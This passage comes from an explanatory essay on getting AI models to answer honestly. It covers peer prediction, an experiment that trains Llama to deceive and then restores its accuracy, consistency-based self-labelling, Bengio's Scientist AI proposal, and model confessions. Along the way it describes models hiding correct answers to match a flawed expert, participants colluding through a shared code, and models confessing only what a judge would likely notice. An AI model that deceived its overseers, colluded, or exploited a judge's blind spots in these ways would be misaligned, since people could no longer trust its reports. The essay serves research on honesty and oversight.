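Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the participants and experts start with the same probabilities for how everyone's answers are related, nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie, and no other stable arrangement gives higher rewards. Real models don't all start with the same assumptions, but a second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately the best strategy if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population.

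#### When everyone is wrong

These results support honest answers, but they don't guarantee that those answers are true. If every participant mistakenly believes that the circle turns three times, answering 3 is honest and predicts the other answers well, so the method doesn't penalise it.

A model that knows the right answer can also have a reason to hide it if the expert doesn't understand how the answers are related. Suppose the right answer is 4, the common mistake is 3, and the expert initially gives a 60% probability that another participant will answer 3. The expert raises this to 90% if the model answers 3 but lowers it to 30% if the model answers 4, because the expert doesn't realise that people who know the right answer can still expect others to make the common mistake. If the other participant does answer 3, the model scores 0.41 for answering 3 and -0.69 for answering 4. A model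 that expects the common mistake therefore does best to repeat it, so it is again predicting human conclusions. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the expert shares the participants' assumptions.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that a participant gets no reward for reporting something only it knows if that fact has no bearing on anyone else's report. Such knowledge may be just what a developer wants to elicit. Participants could also collude by agreeing on a code that makes their answers predictable without making them true. The researchers suggest using a large and diverse group to reduce both problems, but they call this a heuristic and aren't satisfied with it.

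#### Recovering honesty after training to deceive

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model. The second round of training still recovered most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 fields. It also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

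The researchers also compared how well different scores identified participants instructed to deceive. A direct judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including when the participant was more than 100 times as large as the expert. This is encouraging because a human labeller may be in the expert's position.

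But Llama had been answering these questions correctly before the researchers trained it to deceive, so the experiment restored answers that earlier training had suppressed. Peer prediction seemed to make little difference to models that hadn't been trained to deceive. The experiment doesn't test whether the method can get a model to give an answer that conflicts with what most people believe.

### Training for consistent answers

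A developer can apply a similar idea to a single model by looking for a set of labels that support one another. The large-scale version of the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has four steps:

1. The pretrained model labels all the questions itself, and a program resolves any contradictions, such as two conflicting verdicts on the same claim.
2. The developer divides the questions into groups, trains a copy of the model on the labels for all but one group, and has it relabel the group it hasn't seen.
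3. After every group has had its turn, with new contradictions resolved each time, the developer combines the new labels and trains the model on them.
4. The process repeats.

Labels are kept if the model can predict them from the other labels. Random mistakes tend to disappear because nothing else in the data supports them. The model itself judges the labels, so this process can't introduce a human labeller's mistakes, but it can't add new facts either.

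*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched training on correct labels in some tests. It proves that they succeed when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that produced the data well. This condition is least likely to hold where the pretraining text is systematically wrong.

A model could label a set of old superstitions about broken mirrors, black cats and ladders all false or all true. Either way, each label helps to predict the rest and there are no contradictions. Consistency therefore can't decide between the two sets of labels, and the result depends on which one the pretrained model favors. Its training data includes plenty of text that dismisses superstitions, so it would probably choose correctly. There would be little such text to correct a misconception that nearly every writer shares, and the final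 labels might then describe what people believe, even though they are consistent.

### Treating human statements as evidence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a system called Scientist AI, designed to explain observations without imitating people or trying to please them. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses them to answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty in both. The system would treat a human statement as one more observation to explain.

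On this approach, the record for the hotel program would be "the skimmer wrote 'no fault'", and whether there is a fault would be a separate unknown. Suppose the model initially thinks a fault 70% likely. How far the statement should move it depends on why the labeller would have made it:

| Who wrote "no fault" | How often they write it if there is a fault | How often they write it if there isn't | Probability of a fault afterwards |
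|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmer who passes nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Engineer with the partial test | 50% | 100% | 54% |
| Tester | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Imitation would train the model to output "no fault" in all three cases. Here the skimmer's verdict doesn't change the model's belief, because he would have written the same thing whether or not there was a fault. The model can predict his verdict perfectly without agreeing with it.

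It is hard to teach the model what the separate unknown means. Almost everything in its data records what somebody said, and even test results usually reach it as reports. Developers could mark some facts, such as proofs and measurements, as settled, but the model might learn that "settled" means "accepted by careful people" and answer other questions by predicting what those people would say. The 2025 paper is a research proposal without experiments, so it doesn't show which meaning a trained system would learn.

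### From conduct to facts

Most of the experiments on confessions and self-reports ask a model about its own conduct: whether it followed its instructions, what its secret objective was, or whether its last answer was true. A judge can often check the answer by reading the conversation, and researchers who planted a secret objective already know what it is. The hotel's owner is asking about his program, not about the model's conduct.

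A reader of Barak and colleagues' paper objected that confessions may fail when a model has done something wrong that a person would be unlikely to notice. The model might act as a human simulator and confess only what a person would conclude from the obvious signs. If it claimed that everything was fine, the judge would find that claim as hard to check as the original work. The reader expected confessions to help while models are still bad at predicting what they can get away with, but to help much less once models get better at this.

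The condition for confessions shows why. If a model has approved the hotel program despite its suspicions, it could claim in its confession that it found no problem, which the judge might accept 95% of the time, or it could say that the unseen routine probably returns the day of the year, which the judge might accept 60% of the time because nobody can open the file. The honest confession would then earn less, although the same judge would have rewarded honesty about obvious cheating.

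Another, more hopeful reader suggested that pretraining may already give a model something like an honest character, which later training may only need to strengthen. If so, some mistaken rewards would do no lasting harm. A third reader replied that this is true of random mistakes but not of a consistent bias, which fits the results of the experiments with small teachers and large students.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest tests so far. An overseer who couldn't read the cipher wouldn't know the coded instruction, so a model that only predicted the overseer's conclusion couldn't have revealed it. After training and prompting, the model often revealed it. On the mathematics problems, which concern facts about the world rather than the model's conduct, the model also gave more correct answers without having seen any labels for the task.

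In both cases the model had already demonstrated its knowledge, by following the instruction or by answering correctly when given the password. A model trained only on the skimmer's labels might never have answered correctly about programs like the hotel's, so honesty training would have no correct behavior to restore.
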